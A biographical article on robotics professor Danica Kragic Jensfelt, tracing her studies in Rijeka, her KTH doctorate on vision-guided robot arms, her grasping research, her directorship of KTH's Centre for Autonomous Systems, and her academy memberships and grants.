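# Danica Kragic Jensfelt: the career of a robotics professor, from Rijeka to KTH and the Swedish academies

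## Studies in Rijeka and the doctorate at KTH, up to 2001

Danica Kragic Jensfelt, born in Rijeka, Croatia, in 1971, is professor of computer science at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, the technical university in Stockholm. She works on robots that see, grasp and handle objects. The engineering association IEEE made her a Fellow for "contributions to vision-based systems and robotic object manipulation", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Roboticist Danica Kragic Talks Autonomous Systems, Ethics, and Being Featured by Vogue*. She came to KTH as one of the first doctoral students of a new robotics centre, which she later directed, when Swedish robotics still dealt largely with factory machines. Her papers appear under the shorter name Danica Kragic.

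### From Rijeka to Stockholm

Kragic learned to program before she studied engineering. In an interview with Yachts Croatia, *Danica Kragić Jensfelt*, she recalled turning towards mathematics applied to computing at secondary school. She finished gymnasium, the academic secondary school, in Rijeka in 1990, according to the biography accompanying her lecture for the Croatian Academy of Sciences and Arts, *Vizije robotike i robotski vid*. She had wanted to study in Zagreb, but there was no money for it, so she studied mechanical engineering at the Technical Faculty in Rijeka. As she remembers it, three women and about a hundred men started the programme, and two of the women were left at the end. Her *Curriculum Vitae* from about 2012 lists a post as teaching assistant at the University of Rijeka from 1991 to 1995, which covers most of her time as a student.

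The sources agree that she graduated in 1995, and a later version of her *Curriculum Vitae* (Kragic, 2022) describes the degree as an MSc in mechanical engineering. They differ more on when she became interested in robotics. According to IEEE Spectrum, she discovered a passion for it at the University of Rijeka. *Oral-History:Danica Kragic* (Asaro and Šabanović, 2015), an interview for an archive of robotics pioneers, gives her own account, which is more modest and more plausible. She said she had always liked building and programming things, but had done no robotics research and had never planned a doctorate in it until she saw an advertisement for doctoral posts at KTH that sounded interesting.

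She told Asaro and Šabanović that this was around 1997. *Danica Kragic is on a mission to create ethical robots*, an interview in the Swedish engineering company SKF's magazine *Evolution*, gives the date as 1996. Both could be roughly right if she saw the notice late in 1996 and moved the next year. The older CV lists her as a doctoral candidate from 1997, and she told *Yachts Croatia* that she arrived that year. In the same interview, however, she said she had been in Sweden for 26 years, which is one year too many for a 1997 arrival if she was speaking in 2022.

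Her CV has no entry between the end of her teaching job in 1995 and the start of her doctoral studies in 1997. In interviews, she goes straight from her Rijeka degree to the advertisement for the Stockholm post.

### A centre for robots outside the factory

The posts were at the Centre for Autonomous Systems (CAS), an interdisciplinary robotics centre that KTH had started in 1996. A single grant from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research funded the centre. The foundation's *Autonomous Systems* record lists 73 million Swedish kronor to KTH for research and graduate training in robotics from 1 January 1996 to 31 December 2002, a little more than 10 million kronor a year. (The summary in the same record puts the end in 2001.) The stated aim was to develop industrially relevant systems that could work on their own for long periods, in familiar or unfamiliar surroundings, on jobs that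 are dangerous or dull for people, such as cleaning, transport and supervision.

Henrik Christensen, a specialist in robot vision with degrees from Aalborg University, ran the centre. Christensen (2006), in *Henrik I. Christensen*, describes himself as its founding director, from 1996 to 2006. He and Jan-Olof Eklundh, a professor of computer vision at KTH, became Kragic's two doctoral supervisors.

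CAS took on its first doctoral students as a group, eight to ten of them by Kragic's recollection, and gave each a project. Among them were Magnus Egerstedt and Patric Jensfelt, both robotics professors by the time of the 2015 interview. Kragic was the only woman, the only foreigner and the only one without a KTH degree. Most of the others already knew KTH's programming environment, but she did not, and she spoke no Swedish, the language of some of the courses. "I hated everything about it," she told SKF Evolution of the beginning. Computer science was also formally a new field for her. The advertisement had not specified it, and she told Asaro and Šabanović that she ended up in it by chance, though it took her back to what she had done at school.

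In the mid-1990s, Sweden had a strong robot industry in ABB, one of the earliest manufacturers of industrial robots, but little research on service robots, which help people in homes, hospitals and other everyday places. CAS set out to do that research and expected industry to follow with projects. Kragic remembers that ABB was not much interested.

The case for service robots rested largely on demography. In *Computational Vision for Interaction with People and Robots*, Christensen, Kragic and Sandberg expected the number of elderly and retired people to grow by more than 30 percent over 25 years, and the number of people over 85 to double. They proposed robots as one way to help with cleaning, dressing and moving about. Their standard example was fetching a carton of milk. The robot has to drive to the kitchen, open the refrigerator, decide whether the milk is in view, pick it out from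 its surroundings, recognise it, bring the arm alongside, grasp it and hand it over. They noted that researchers had studied each step separately, but that work on combining them was still at an early stage.

The first robot the group bought was a PUMA arm, a bulky industrial machine. It came with its own factory programming language but no gripper, so the students built something like a paddle for it in the workshop. Later they mounted the arm on an XR-4000, a large wheeled platform, and used three PCs to control the different parts. Kragic describes the result as heavy and rather dangerous.

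### Steering an arm by camera

Kragic completed her thesis, *Visual Servoing for Manipulation: Robustness and Integration Issues*, in June 2001. Manipulation here means everything a robot does to objects with its arms and hands. Visual servoing means using camera images to steer the robot continuously, so that it corrects errors as it moves. A factory arm can do without this if the part always lies in the same place, or if engineers choose the lighting and background to make the part easy to spot, but neither condition holds in a living room.

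The method is a loop with two halves, tracking and control. Kragić and Christensen (2001), in *Cue Integration for Visual Servoing*, divide tracking into three jobs: detecting the target in the image, matching it from one image to the next, and estimating how it is moving. Control then reduces the distance between where the target point is in the image and where it ought to be. In simplified notation the rule is

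v = K · J⁺ · (g − p)

where p is the current position of the point in the image, g is its goal, and v is the velocity command for the robot. J, the image Jacobian, is a matrix that relates motions of the robot to motions in the picture. Its pseudoinverse J⁺ works in the other direction, from a wanted motion in the picture to a motion of the arm. The constant K sets the pace. To take an invented figure, with K at 0.5 per second a point 40 pixels from its goal sets off at 20 pixels per second and slows as the gap closes. Then the camera delivers a new image, the computer measures p again, and the calculation repeats.

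All of this depends on p being right, and p was the least reliable part. In the late 1990s many researchers avoided the problem by sticking artificial markers on the objects or giving the computer an exact geometric model in advance. Without such help the computer has to rely on visual cues, simple measurements such as colour or movement, and each cue fails in some circumstances. A colour tracker will drift to anything of the same colour. Correlation, which searches each new image for the patch most similar to a stored picture of the target, fails when the target turns, changes size or disappears behind something. Motion detection responds to anything that moves. Disparity, the difference between the images from two side-by-side cameras, can be measured only where surfaces have enough texture to match. Kragic and Christensen concentrated on combining several unreliable cues rather than improving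 each one.

Most earlier work on combining cues had used Bayesian statistics, which requires prior probabilities and a model of how likely each measurement is for each possible state of the scene. Kragić and Christensen objected that such models can be hard to supply and hard to check while the robot is running. KTH's summary of the research, *Voting Based Visual Cue Integration*, states the alternative, that weak models are enough when many visual features are available.

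### The 2001 experiments

Kragić and Christensen tested the idea on five cues: colour, correlation, motion, disparity and edges. For the edge cue, they searched for pairs of parallel lines because the gripper had two parallel jaws. They compared two ways of combining the cues.

One was voting, in which at least two of the five cues had to agree on a position before it counted. The computer kept adjusting the weight of each cue according to how far its estimate lay from the combined one. Voting is attractive because if each cue is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two out of five are right about 97 percent of the time. Kragić and Christensen conceded that equal reliability is unrealistic. Independence is also doubtful, because an object that passes in front of the target can disable several cues at once.

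The other was fuzzy logic, in which a position can partly belong to the target. For each cue, the degree of belonging rose with the number of responding pixels in a five-by-five neighbourhood. The computer combined these degrees by taking minima and maxima, with no weights to adjust.

Kragić and Christensen filmed a PUMA 560 arm from about two metres away, using two colour cameras set 20 centimetres apart on a motorised mount. The images measured 320 by 240 pixels, and a 233 MHz Pentium computer did all the processing without special vision hardware. For each of three tests, they recorded the arm in motion, kept every tenth frame up to a total of 30, and measured the distance in pixels between the estimated and true positions of the gripper.

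In the easiest test, the arm moved about a metre in a straight line against an uncluttered background, though the objects in view shared the gripper's colour. Most cues tracked the gripper adequately, but disparity did not, because the gripper had too little texture. Voting relied heavily on correlation and gave much the same result as correlation alone. The standard deviation of the tracking error was about 2 pixels overall. Fuzzy fusion was steady but had a larger average error, so neither method showed much benefit from using five cues in this test.

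When there was clutter behind the arm, the background changed the appearance of the tracked patch from frame to frame, and correlation gave wrong results. The voting scheme then reduced the weight of correlation, which limited the error. The fuzzy method had no comparable correction and gained no robustness.

The hardest test added other moving objects and partly hid the gripper. The motion cue could not distinguish one moving object from another, and both colour and correlation failed. The fuzzy tracker barely reduced their errors, and Kragić and Christensen concluded that this form of fuzzy fusion was unsuitable for this task. Voting varied little over the sequence and performed best overall.

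They then used voting to guide the arm in two real tasks, picking up a can from a table and a toy-sized alignment task in which a car's wheels had to end up parallel to a road. In both tasks, a person first marked the points to follow in the image, and for the can the final position was known beforehand. The tasks therefore demonstrated the servo loop, but the robot was not yet finding objects for itself. Thirty frames per test is also a small sample, and all show the same gripper in the same laboratory.

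### How the vote works

The clearest statement of the voting rule comes from a later paper that draws on the thesis, Kragic and Christensen (2003), in *Robust Visual Servoing*. Each cue i gives every candidate position a a response Oᵢ(a). The computer multiplies each response by the weight of its cue, adds them up,

score(a) = w₁O₁(a) + w₂O₂(a) + … + wₙOₙ(a)

and picks the position with the highest score. There are four cues in this version: colour, motion, correlation and intensity variation, which measures how much the brightness varies within small patches. Kragic and Christensen found suitable weights by experiment and printed two sets, one for objects with a uniform surface and one for objects with a strongly textured one.

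Suppose the colour and intensity variation cues both respond fully to position A and not at all to position B, while the motion and correlation cues do the reverse.

| Cue | Favours | Weight, uniform surface | Weight, textured surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | A | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Intensity variation | A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Motion | B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Correlation | B | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Total for A | | 0.65 | 0.45 |
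| Total for B | | 0.35 | 0.55 |

With the same evidence from the camera, A wins by 0.65 to 0.35 on a uniform surface, and B wins by 0.55 to 0.45 on a textured one. The weights make sense because a plain red box is easy to find by colour but has little pattern for correlation to match, whereas a printed package has plenty of pattern but is harder to find by colour. In practice, each pixel's response is graded from 0 to 255, and if several pixels tie for the highest response, the computer takes their average position.

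Kragic examined four weighting schemes in the thesis: fixed weights, equal weights, weights that depend on how close a cue came to the predicted position in the latest frame, and weights that depend on how often a cue had agreed with the others over the whole sequence.

She also compared two voting schemes. In response fusion, the cues vote on where the target is, as in the example above. In action fusion, they vote on how it is moving, with a choice of eight directions and 20 speeds. The two schemes' results differed widely over 30 runs with the texture-based weights. A run counted as a success only if the target stayed inside the tracked window throughout.

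| Method | Successes out of 30 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Response fusion | 27 | 90% |
| Action fusion | 22 | 73.3% |
| Colour alone | 18 | 60% |
| Correlation alone | 12 | 40% |
| Motion alone | 7 | 23.3% |

In one sequence with a package of raisins, the colour tracker failed around frame 300, when it moved to a box of the same colour and never came back. Both fusion methods stayed with the raisins.

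Kragic and Christensen concluded that fusion beats any single cue. Their figures show that voting mainly made the robot less likely to lose its target, and they give less support to the claim for accuracy. When both camera and object moved, the mean error measure was 9 for response fusion, barely better than the 10 for colour alone, and action fusion did worse than colour, at 13.

### From tracking to grasping: the months at Columbia

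A robot can drive towards a package of rice using only the package's position in the camera image, but to pick it up the robot needs the object's pose, its position and orientation in three dimensions. Kragic and Christensen therefore worked from coarse to fine. At a metre or more, the object takes up too little of the image for a full pose estimate, so the robot guides its approach by voting on simple cues. Close up, it compares the camera image with 96 stored views to get a rough pose, then lays a wire-frame model of the object over the image and shifts the model until its lines match the edges found there.

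The "integration" in the thesis title refers to this combination of methods. In *Visual Servoing Meets the Real World*, Kragic and Christensen (2002) remarked that the basic techniques of visual servoing were mature, but few researchers had reported systems that worked from start to finish. The existing examples, such as welding and highway driving, came from settings that engineers could model in detail beforehand.

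In the final year of her doctorate, Kragic made her first long stay abroad, spending six or seven months at Columbia University in New York. She worked there with Peter Allen, a robotics professor, on grasping and real-time model-based tracking. Neither CV lists the visit among her posts, presumably because she was still a doctoral student. Her closest collaborator at Columbia was Andrew Miller, who worked with Allen on GraspIt!, a program that simulates robot hands and rates the stability of possible grasps.

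Her tracker complemented GraspIt!, a grasp planner, because it could supply the object location that the planner needed but could not determine where to put the fingers. In the experiment Kragic and Christensen describe in the 2002 paper, the camera system estimated the pose of an L-shaped object and passed it to GraspIt!, which helped a person choose a stable grasp. The robot's arm then moved to the starting position and its hand closed.

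After three years among about eight fellow students in Stockholm, she found few doctoral students at Columbia working on her problem. Miller had a job elsewhere during the day and came to the laboratory in the evening, which made for long days. She spent some of the time at talks and with the neighbouring graphics and computer vision groups, including Shree Nayar's. Her system made its first estimate of an object's pose using a stored-view method adapted from one that Nayar and two colleagues had published in 1996.

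## From postdoc to professor and centre director, 2001 to 2018

Kragic became a full professor at KTH about seven years after finishing her doctorate. Towards the end of her doctorate, CAS offered her a postdoc position because the centre was still growing and needed senior staff. She took it, but she told Asaro and Šabanović that she also wanted to see what it was like to work somewhere else.

The dates come mainly from two of Kragic Jensfelt's CVs. The one from 2017 includes her research visits but not her junior ranks at KTH. A later one, with entries up to 2021, includes the ranks but fewer visits.

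| Post | 2017 CV | Later CV |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc, CAS | 2001–2002 | 2001–2002 |
| Johns Hopkins University, Baltimore | 2003 and 2006 | 2003 |
| INRIA, Rennes | 2004 | 2004 |
| Brown University, Providence | 2006 | – |
| Assistant professor, KTH | – | 2004–2006 |
| Docent, KTH | 2006 | 2006 |
| Associate professor, KTH | – | 2007–2008 |
| Professor, KTH | from 2008 | from 2008 |
| Deputy director, CAS | 2007–Dec 2008 | – |
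| Director, CAS | from 2008 | 2008–2018 |
| Head of the computer vision laboratory | 2010–2015 | 2010–2014 |
| Vice dean | from 2010 | 2012–2017 |

Docent is a Swedish qualification above the doctorate that shows competence to supervise and lead research. Both CVs date the professorship to 2008. In the 2015 interview she said it came "in 2007 I think", but she may have been remembering her promotion to associate professor that year.

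Neither CV describes what she did at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. The Rennes site was a natural choice because François Chaumette, a leading researcher on visual servoing, worked there.

### Splitting surgery into steps

Her invitation to Johns Hopkins resulted from her thesis defence, where the opponent, or outside examiner, was Gregory Hager, a computer scientist at the university. Part of the thesis dealt with the order of steps in a robot's task. To open a door, for example, a robot has to detect the door, drive up to it, find the handle and use a camera to guide its hand there. Hager suggested applying the same thinking to microsurgery, and she joined his group in 2003.

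The surgeon stays in charge in this kind of system. KTH's *Human Machine Collaborative Systems* explains that a person can use a machine's speed and precision while still making the essential decisions, which avoids the difficulties of full autonomy. The same principle applies to handling cells or assembling microscopic machines. The researchers needed software for building such systems, a way to measure their performance, and a model of what the person was doing at each moment.

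To build the model, they started with a trace, the stream of sensor readings from a person performing the task, and tried to divide it into meaningful steps. In a made-up example, a surgeon brings a needle to a vein, lines it up and pushes it in. The trace records one continuous movement, but the surgeon needs different help at each step. During the approach the machine can let the hand move freely, while during insertion it should resist sideways motion. If the computer misjudges the step, it will resist a movement the surgeon needs to make.

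Kragic modestly described the work as developing a system that could do some form of task decomposition. She, Hager and three colleagues published it in 2005. In Stockholm she continued with remotely controlled robots, working with two of her first students, Staffan Ekvall and Daniel Aarno. They worked on recognising what the operator intended and on adaptive "virtual fixtures", software that guides the operator's hand much as a ruler guides a pencil.

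### Running the centre

Christensen, the founding director, moved his main post to the Georgia Institute of Technology in January 2007 and kept only a 5 percent position at KTH while his doctoral students finished. Kragic became deputy director the same year. She dates the end of that post to December 2008 and the start of her directorship to 2008, so she probably took over late that year. The later CV gives 2018 as the end of the directorship, although some biographies written after 2018 still describe her as director.

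She told Asaro and Šabanović in 2015 that CAS had about 25 doctoral students at a time. KTH's undated staff list, *People at CAS*, has 19, along with 12 faculty members and seven researchers. It must date from between 2012 and 2014, judging by the postdocs on it. Nine of the 12 faculty members and 17 of the 19 students belonged to the computer vision laboratory, which Kragic also headed. The rest came from optimisation and automatic control. CAS was still interdisciplinary, but by then it overlapped heavily with her laboratory. The former postdocs on the list include an Andrew Miller, presumably her collaborator from Columbia.

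Funding now came from several sources instead of a single foundation grant. A large part was from the European Union, but she tried to limit the number of EU projects because each brought travel and administration. The Swedish Research Council paid for basic research, while the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and the innovation agency Vinnova paid for work closer to industry. ABB, which had shown little interest in service robots in the 1990s, was now a partner, as was the truck maker Scania. Doctoral students started companies, including Volumental, which makes 3D scans of feet and bodies so that shops can sell shoes and clothes that fit.

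Much of a director's work was applying for this money. Kragic put the success rate for European robotics proposals at 10 to 20 percent, and each proposal took months of negotiation among half a dozen or more universities. Once a project was funded, the coordinator had to decide who should work with whom and press partners for results. She advised, "don't ever invite your friends to projects like that", because they might not be friends at the end.

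The centre was growing quickly. KTH's *News* page for CAS announced five new postdocs in April and May 2011. News also came that May that CAS would arrange ICRA 2016, a leading robotics conference, which Kragic chaired. She was also vice dean of KTH's School of Computer Science and Communication, responsible for its research.

### GRASP and TOMSY

GRASP, the first large European project she coordinated, ran for four years from 1 March 2008. Robot hands at the time could pick up only a few objects, in a few positions. The project's stated aim in CORDIS, the EU's research database, was to "make artificial hands grasp any object", partly by studying how people do it.

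The nine participating organisations were KTH, two universities in Munich, one each in Karlsruhe, Vienna, Lappeenranta and Castellón, a research foundation in Crete, and the prosthetics maker Otto Bock. Otto Bock wanted to know which fingers matter most in everyday life to help it build better prosthetic hands. Heiner Deubel, a psychologist at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, studied how people coordinate their eyes and hands.

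*Emergence of Cognitive Grasping through Introspection, Emulation and Surprise*, a page by TUM, one of the Munich partners, summarises the approach as "predict-act-perceive". The robot predicts what should happen when it grasps something, acts, and compares the outcome with the prediction. A mismatch, the "surprise" of the title, shows where the robot's knowledge needs work.

Kragic gives the budget as 6.8 million euros in both CVs, with 1.2 million for KTH. A copy of the EU's project data, *GRASP*, lists a total cost of 7.87 million euros, of which the EU contributed 5.95 million. The 8 million she mentioned in the 2015 interview is close to the total cost, but the 6.8 million matches neither figure.

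She coordinated a second project, TOMSY, which began on 1 April 2011 and lasted three years, according to KTH's *TOMSY*. Its partners were in Edinburgh, London, Berlin and Granada. The data copy *TOMSY* puts the total cost at just under 4 million euros, 3 million of it from the EU.

TOMSY applied topology, the mathematics of properties that survive bending and stretching, to robot movement. A mug and a bucket differ in size and shape, but the handle of each forms a loop, and a robot that represents the loop can hook a finger through either. Topology also helps with deformable objects, whose shape changes as the robot handles them. Kragic especially liked this project because she got to work with mathematicians, and it led to a further grant from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation.

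### Feeling whether a grasp will hold

When GRASP was half finished, Kragic and Vincze (2010), in *Vision for Robotics*, regarded robot navigation as largely solved and grasping as an open challenge. Cameras were part of the difficulty, because even with a familiar object, a small error in the estimated position can put the fingers in the wrong place, and the robot may detect the error only when the object falls.

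Bekiroglu, Laaksonen and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing grasp stability based on learning and haptic data*, tried to predict from touch, before the robot lifted an object, whether the object would fall. Kragic was a co-author, and Yasemin Bekiroglu was her doctoral student. The accepted manuscript is attached to a GRASP project report, Kyrki, Laaksonen and colleagues (2010), *Hybrid visual-tactile-proprioceptive controller and adaptive grasping on multiple platforms*.

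They used a three-fingered hand with seven joints and six pressure-sensitive pads, which together deliver 486 readings at a time. To reduce that number, they treated each pad as a small image and calculated its moments,

m(p,q) = Σ zᵖ · y^q · f(z,y)

where f is the pressure at the point in column z and row y, and the sum runs over the whole pad. With p and q both zero, this is the total pressure. The other combinations, up to p + q = 2, describe where the pressure is centred and how it spreads. That makes six numbers per pad, or 36 in all, and the seven joint angles bring the total to 43.

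For the training examples, the robot gripped nine objects, including bottles, a pitcher, a box and a soft cylinder. The researchers placed the objects slightly off centre to imitate errors in vision. After each grasp, the robot lifted the object and rotated it up to 120 degrees in each direction. If the object dropped or shifted in the hand, the grasp counted as unstable. The researchers collected 100 stable and 100 unstable grasps per object, 1,800 in total.

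They compared two main kinds of learning. AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules into one decision, classified each grasp using only the final reading, after the fingers had stopped. The other method used a pair of hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of how readings change over time. They trained one model on stable grasps and the other on unstable ones, then gave each new grasp the label of the model that fitted it better.

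| Training data | AdaBoost, final reading | Markov models, whole grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| The eight other objects | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| A plain cylinder only | 68.0% | 64.6% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The drop in the last row suggests that variety in the training data matters a lot. Following the whole grasp made no difference for familiar objects but added almost four points for new ones. The joint angles added only about one point to the AdaBoost results, so most of the useful information was in the pressure data.

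In a demonstration, the robot closed its hand on a bottle and the Markov models predicted that the grasp would fail. The researchers had it lift the bottle anyway, and the bottle fell. A second grasp, which the models classified as stable, held while the robot lifted and turned the bottle.

If half of all grasps would fail and the system misjudges stable and unstable grasps equally often, a robot that lifts only when the prediction is favourable will succeed in 82.5 percent of its lifts instead of 50. When the prediction is unfavourable, it can try another grasp. That failure rate is still high for a robot pouring drinks in someone's home. The result for new objects also holds only if the robot grips them in much the same way as the training objects, and all the real grasps were from the side. The paper established that touch provides usable information about stability. Kragic's group went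 on to ask what else a robot could learn by touch, such as how much milk is left in a carton.

The team also trained on tens of thousands of simulated grasps, with less consistent results. In simulation the Markov models did worse than AdaBoost, and the researchers concluded that the simulated and real data did not match exactly. One possible reason is that they had labelled the simulated grasps with classical formulas for grasp quality, which were soon criticised in a survey that Kragic co-wrote.

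### Choosing a grasp from experience

In *Data-Driven Grasp Synthesis*, Bohg, Morales and colleagues (2013) reviewed how robots choose a grasp from the infinite number available. The survey appeared in a journal in 2014. Its first author, Jeannette Bohg, had been Kragic's doctoral student.

Until about 2000 most researchers used analytic methods, which calculate from the laws of mechanics whether the fingers' contacts can hold an object. A common measure, usually written ε, is based on all the pushes and twists that the fingers can exert through those contacts. The larger ε is, the stronger the disturbance the grasp can withstand in the direction where it is weakest.

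The calculation requires the object's exact shape, its friction and the position of every fingertip, and a robot in a kitchen has no precise values for any of these. Bohg and colleagues cited experiments in which grasps with good classical scores did clearly worse on a real robot than grasps chosen by people. Peter Allen, Kragic's host at Columbia, and a colleague had found that ε predicted stability poorly when the object was slightly out of its expected position, especially for large objects.

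Data-driven methods generate candidate grasps and rank them by experience, which can come from simulation, human demonstrations or the robot's own attempts. They describe a grasp more loosely, by a point on the object, a direction of approach, the angle of the wrist and a starting position for the fingers, so they tolerate small errors. These methods became popular after Miller and Allen released their simulator GraspIt! in 2004. However, they offer no guarantees, and researchers can check them only by experiment.

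Bohg and colleagues sorted the methods by how much information the robot has about the object beforehand. If it has encountered the object before, it has to recognise it, work out its pose and fetch a suitable grasp from a database. If the object only resembles earlier ones, the robot needs a measure of similarity. This is hard to choose, because two mugs may look different but need the same grip, and objects of similar shape may have different uses. With a completely new object, the robot has to rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that the hidden back of the object mirrors the front, or finding the corners of a towel and picking it up there.

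The classification is useful because it shows which problem a method solves. A robot that does well with objects from its database may fail to grasp unfamiliar ones in a stranger's kitchen. The survey's open problems also show how far the field still was from GRASP's aim of grasping anything. Robots had trouble separating an object from its background, learning continuously from experience, planning a sequence of actions, and correcting a grasp that was starting to fail. Many systems avoided the first problem by assuming that everything stood on a flat table.

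### A catalogue of human grasps

The third paper, *The GRASP Taxonomy of Human Grasp Types* by Thomas Feix, Javier Romero and colleagues (2016), compared earlier classifications of human grasps, which overlapped and used different names, and merged them into one. The merged classification includes only grasps in which a single hand holds an object steady, so turning a pen between the fingers does not count.

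They arrived at 33 types of grasp and arranged them by four properties. The first is whether the grasp is for power, as with a hammer, for precision, as with a needle, or something in between. The other three are the position of the thumb, which surfaces of the hand press against each other, and which fingers act together as a unit. Looking only at the hand and ignoring the object's size and shape leaves 17 types.

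The taxonomy gave roboticists and designers of artificial hands a common vocabulary and a checklist of grips they might try to reproduce in a new hand, but it does not specify which grip a robot should choose.

Learned grasping has since changed, partly through work by Kragic's own group. Bekiroglu and colleagues had decided in advance which 43 numbers to calculate. In 2014 Marianna Madry, Kragic and two colleagues had the computer find useful patterns in the tactile data on its own, and their method outperformed earlier ones by a wide margin. Researchers now train large neural networks on far bigger collections of images and robot movements. *Robotic Grasping from Classical to Modern* (2022) treats the quantity and quality of the data as essential, alongside the method.

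### Students and postdocs

By the time of the later CV, Kragic had supervised 24 completed doctoral theses and was supervising ten more. Of 20 former postdocs, ten held faculty positions, three of them as full professors, and seven led groups in industry.

Ekvall and Aarno, from her first years as a supervisor, both left to work for companies. She joked to Asaro and Šabanović that she might have scared the two students off, or that they had watched her struggle with her own academic career and decided to "do something normal".

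Several later students stayed in research. Bohg and Romero both finished in 2011 and went to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Bohg joined Stefan Schaal's robotics department, and Romero went to work with Michael Black, a computer vision researcher who had been a guest professor at CAS. Bohg and others also accompanied a robot from Los Angeles to Frankfurt. Kragic called it "the first robot that ever boarded a plane". Bekiroglu finished in 2012, stayed at CAS as a postdoc and later worked at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Ville Kyrki, a postdoc with Kragic in 2003 and 2005, led work on touch at Lappeenranta, one of the GRASP partners, and then moved to Aalto University.

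## Academies, grants and appointments, 2007 to 2025

Kragic Jensfelt received her first major award, the Early Academic Career Award of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, in 2007, six years after her doctorate. In 2008 the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research named her a Research Leader of the Future, with a grant of about 0.9 million euros. Both awards were for early-career researchers. Her elections to academies began in 2011 and her appointments to company boards in 2016.

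### Election to the academies

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (KVA), founded in 1739, is Sweden's general science academy and awards the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. It had about 450 Swedish and 175 foreign members, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Three new members elected to the Academy*. One of the three new members was Michael Black, the former guest professor at CAS. KVA sorts its members into subject classes and elects new ones at its general meeting. Membership is mainly an honour, but members can nominate candidates for the two Nobel Prizes and serve on the academy's committees.

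The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences elected Kragic Jensfelt on 9 November 2011, when she was 40. Its announcement lists five members elected that day. She and Magnus Berggren, a professor of organic electronics at Linköping University, were the two in the class for engineering sciences. She sat on the academy's research policy committee from 2012 to 2016 and gave its annual keynote lecture in 2014.

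KTH's *Danica Kragic elected into the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences* (2011) confirms that she already belonged to the Young Academy of Sweden, an academy for researchers at an earlier stage of their careers. Both her CVs date her membership to 2011, and in the earlier one she calls herself a founding member (Kragic Jensfelt, 2017).

The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) is more closely tied to business. It has around 1,300 elected fellows and 250 member companies. According to IVA, its 12 divisions propose new fellows and the Assembly of the Academy makes the final choice. Fellows come from companies, public bodies and universities. Much of the academy's work consists of projects and seminars on industrial and research policy.

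Her CVs give 2015 as the year of her election to IVA, and the academy's magazine described her as a new fellow that December (IVA, 2015). The same issue has short profiles of 15 new fellows but not of her, so the academy probably elected her at an earlier meeting that year.

The Croatian Academy of Sciences and Arts made her a corresponding member in its Department of Technical Sciences on 16 May 2024, according to the academy's *Kragić Jensfelt Danica*. Academies give corresponding membership mainly to scholars who work abroad.

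### The large grants

She coordinated the European projects GRASP and TOMSY for several universities. The grants below funded her own research or projects she led in Sweden. The years come from her later CV.

| Year | Funder and grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | European Research Council (ERC), Starting Grant, FLEXBOT | €1.4 million | Flexible handling of objects, using statistical learning and topology |
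| 2014 | Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (KAW), project grant | SEK 18.6 million over five years | Robots that learn new tasks and make better decisions |
| 2015 | Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, Factories of the Future | €2.5 million | Cooperation between people and robots in production |
| 2018 | KAW, Wallenberg Scholar | €1.5 million | Robots that learn from people and work in everyday places |
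| 2019 | ERC, Advanced Grant, BIRD | SEK 27.5 million over five years | Two-handed handling of rigid and deformable objects |
| 2020 | Swedish Research Council, professor grant | SEK 47 million over ten years | Autonomous systems that learn to interact with each other and with people |

The ERC dates vary because a grant has a call, an announcement and a start, often in different years. FLEXBOT belonged to the 2011 call but ran from 1 January 2012 to the end of 2017, according to a copy of the EU's project data, *FLEXBOT*. The 2017 CV gives 2012 in the opening biography and 2011 in the list of grants. The biography on the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's website also gives 2012. The CVs round the amount up to 1.5 million euros.

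BIRD's dates are a year apart for the same reason. The grant came under the ERC's 2019 work programme and started on 1 September 2020, according to KTH's list of grant holders. KTH announced it in April 2020.

The name "Starting Grant" is a little misleading for the first grant, because Kragic Jensfelt had held her doctorate for ten years by 2011. Ardell, in *KTH researcher receives large ERC grant for robotics study*, describes Starting Grants as open to researchers up to seven years after their doctorate. At that time, however, the ERC ran a single competition for early-career researchers and those a few years further on, and it only created a separate Consolidator Grant in 2013. Kragic Jensfelt's later CV more accurately calls the award a "Starting/Consolidator Grant".

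She competed for the Advanced Grant against established researchers from every field. The ERC received 1,881 applications and funded 185, just under 10 percent.

The Swedish Research Council's grant is the largest and longest in the table. KTH's *She teaches robots to use the internet* (2020) describes the grant's purpose as basic research, which suits a ten-year term because the researcher does not have to promise a product. Together, this grant and BIRD brought in about 10 million kronor a year while both were running. Not adjusted for inflation, that is about what all of CAS received each year from its founding grant in the late 1990s.

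The Wallenberg Scholars programme gives leading researchers in Sweden up to 20 million kronor for five years of independent research, with the possibility of five more. In April 2024, WASP announced that Kragic Jensfelt was one of four researchers in its network to receive an extension (WASP 2024). The announcement dates her start as a Scholar to 2017, while her CV gives 2018. Her CV lists a 2018 KAW grant of 1.5 million euros called SMART, which is presumably the Scholar grant under its project name.

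Kragic Jensfelt also takes part in a seventh grant, though she is not one of its three principal holders. It is an ERC Synergy Grant, a type the council gives to small groups of researchers with complementary skills, and it funds D2Smell, a project that aims to record a scent in one place and recreate it in another. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Johan Lundström receives ERC Synergy Grant to develop digital scent transmission* (2023), three other researchers share the 11.8 million euros: Lundström in Stockholm, Noam Sobel in Israel and Jonathan Williams in Germany. Her KTH profile page, *Danica Kragic Jensfelt*, describes her as a recipient of an ERC Synergy Grant, but KTH's list of grant holders has her as a team member through Karolinska Institutet.

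### What BIRD set out to do

BIRD stands for Bimanual Manipulation of Rigid and Deformable Objects, where "bimanual" means two-handed. Robots could already lift, carry and put down objects, but Ardell gives washing up by hand, buttoning a shirt, cutting hair and peeling potatoes as examples of what they could not yet do. Most of these jobs need two hands that respond to each other. When a person peels a potato, one hand holds and turns it while the other guides the peeler, and if one pushes harder, the other has to resist.

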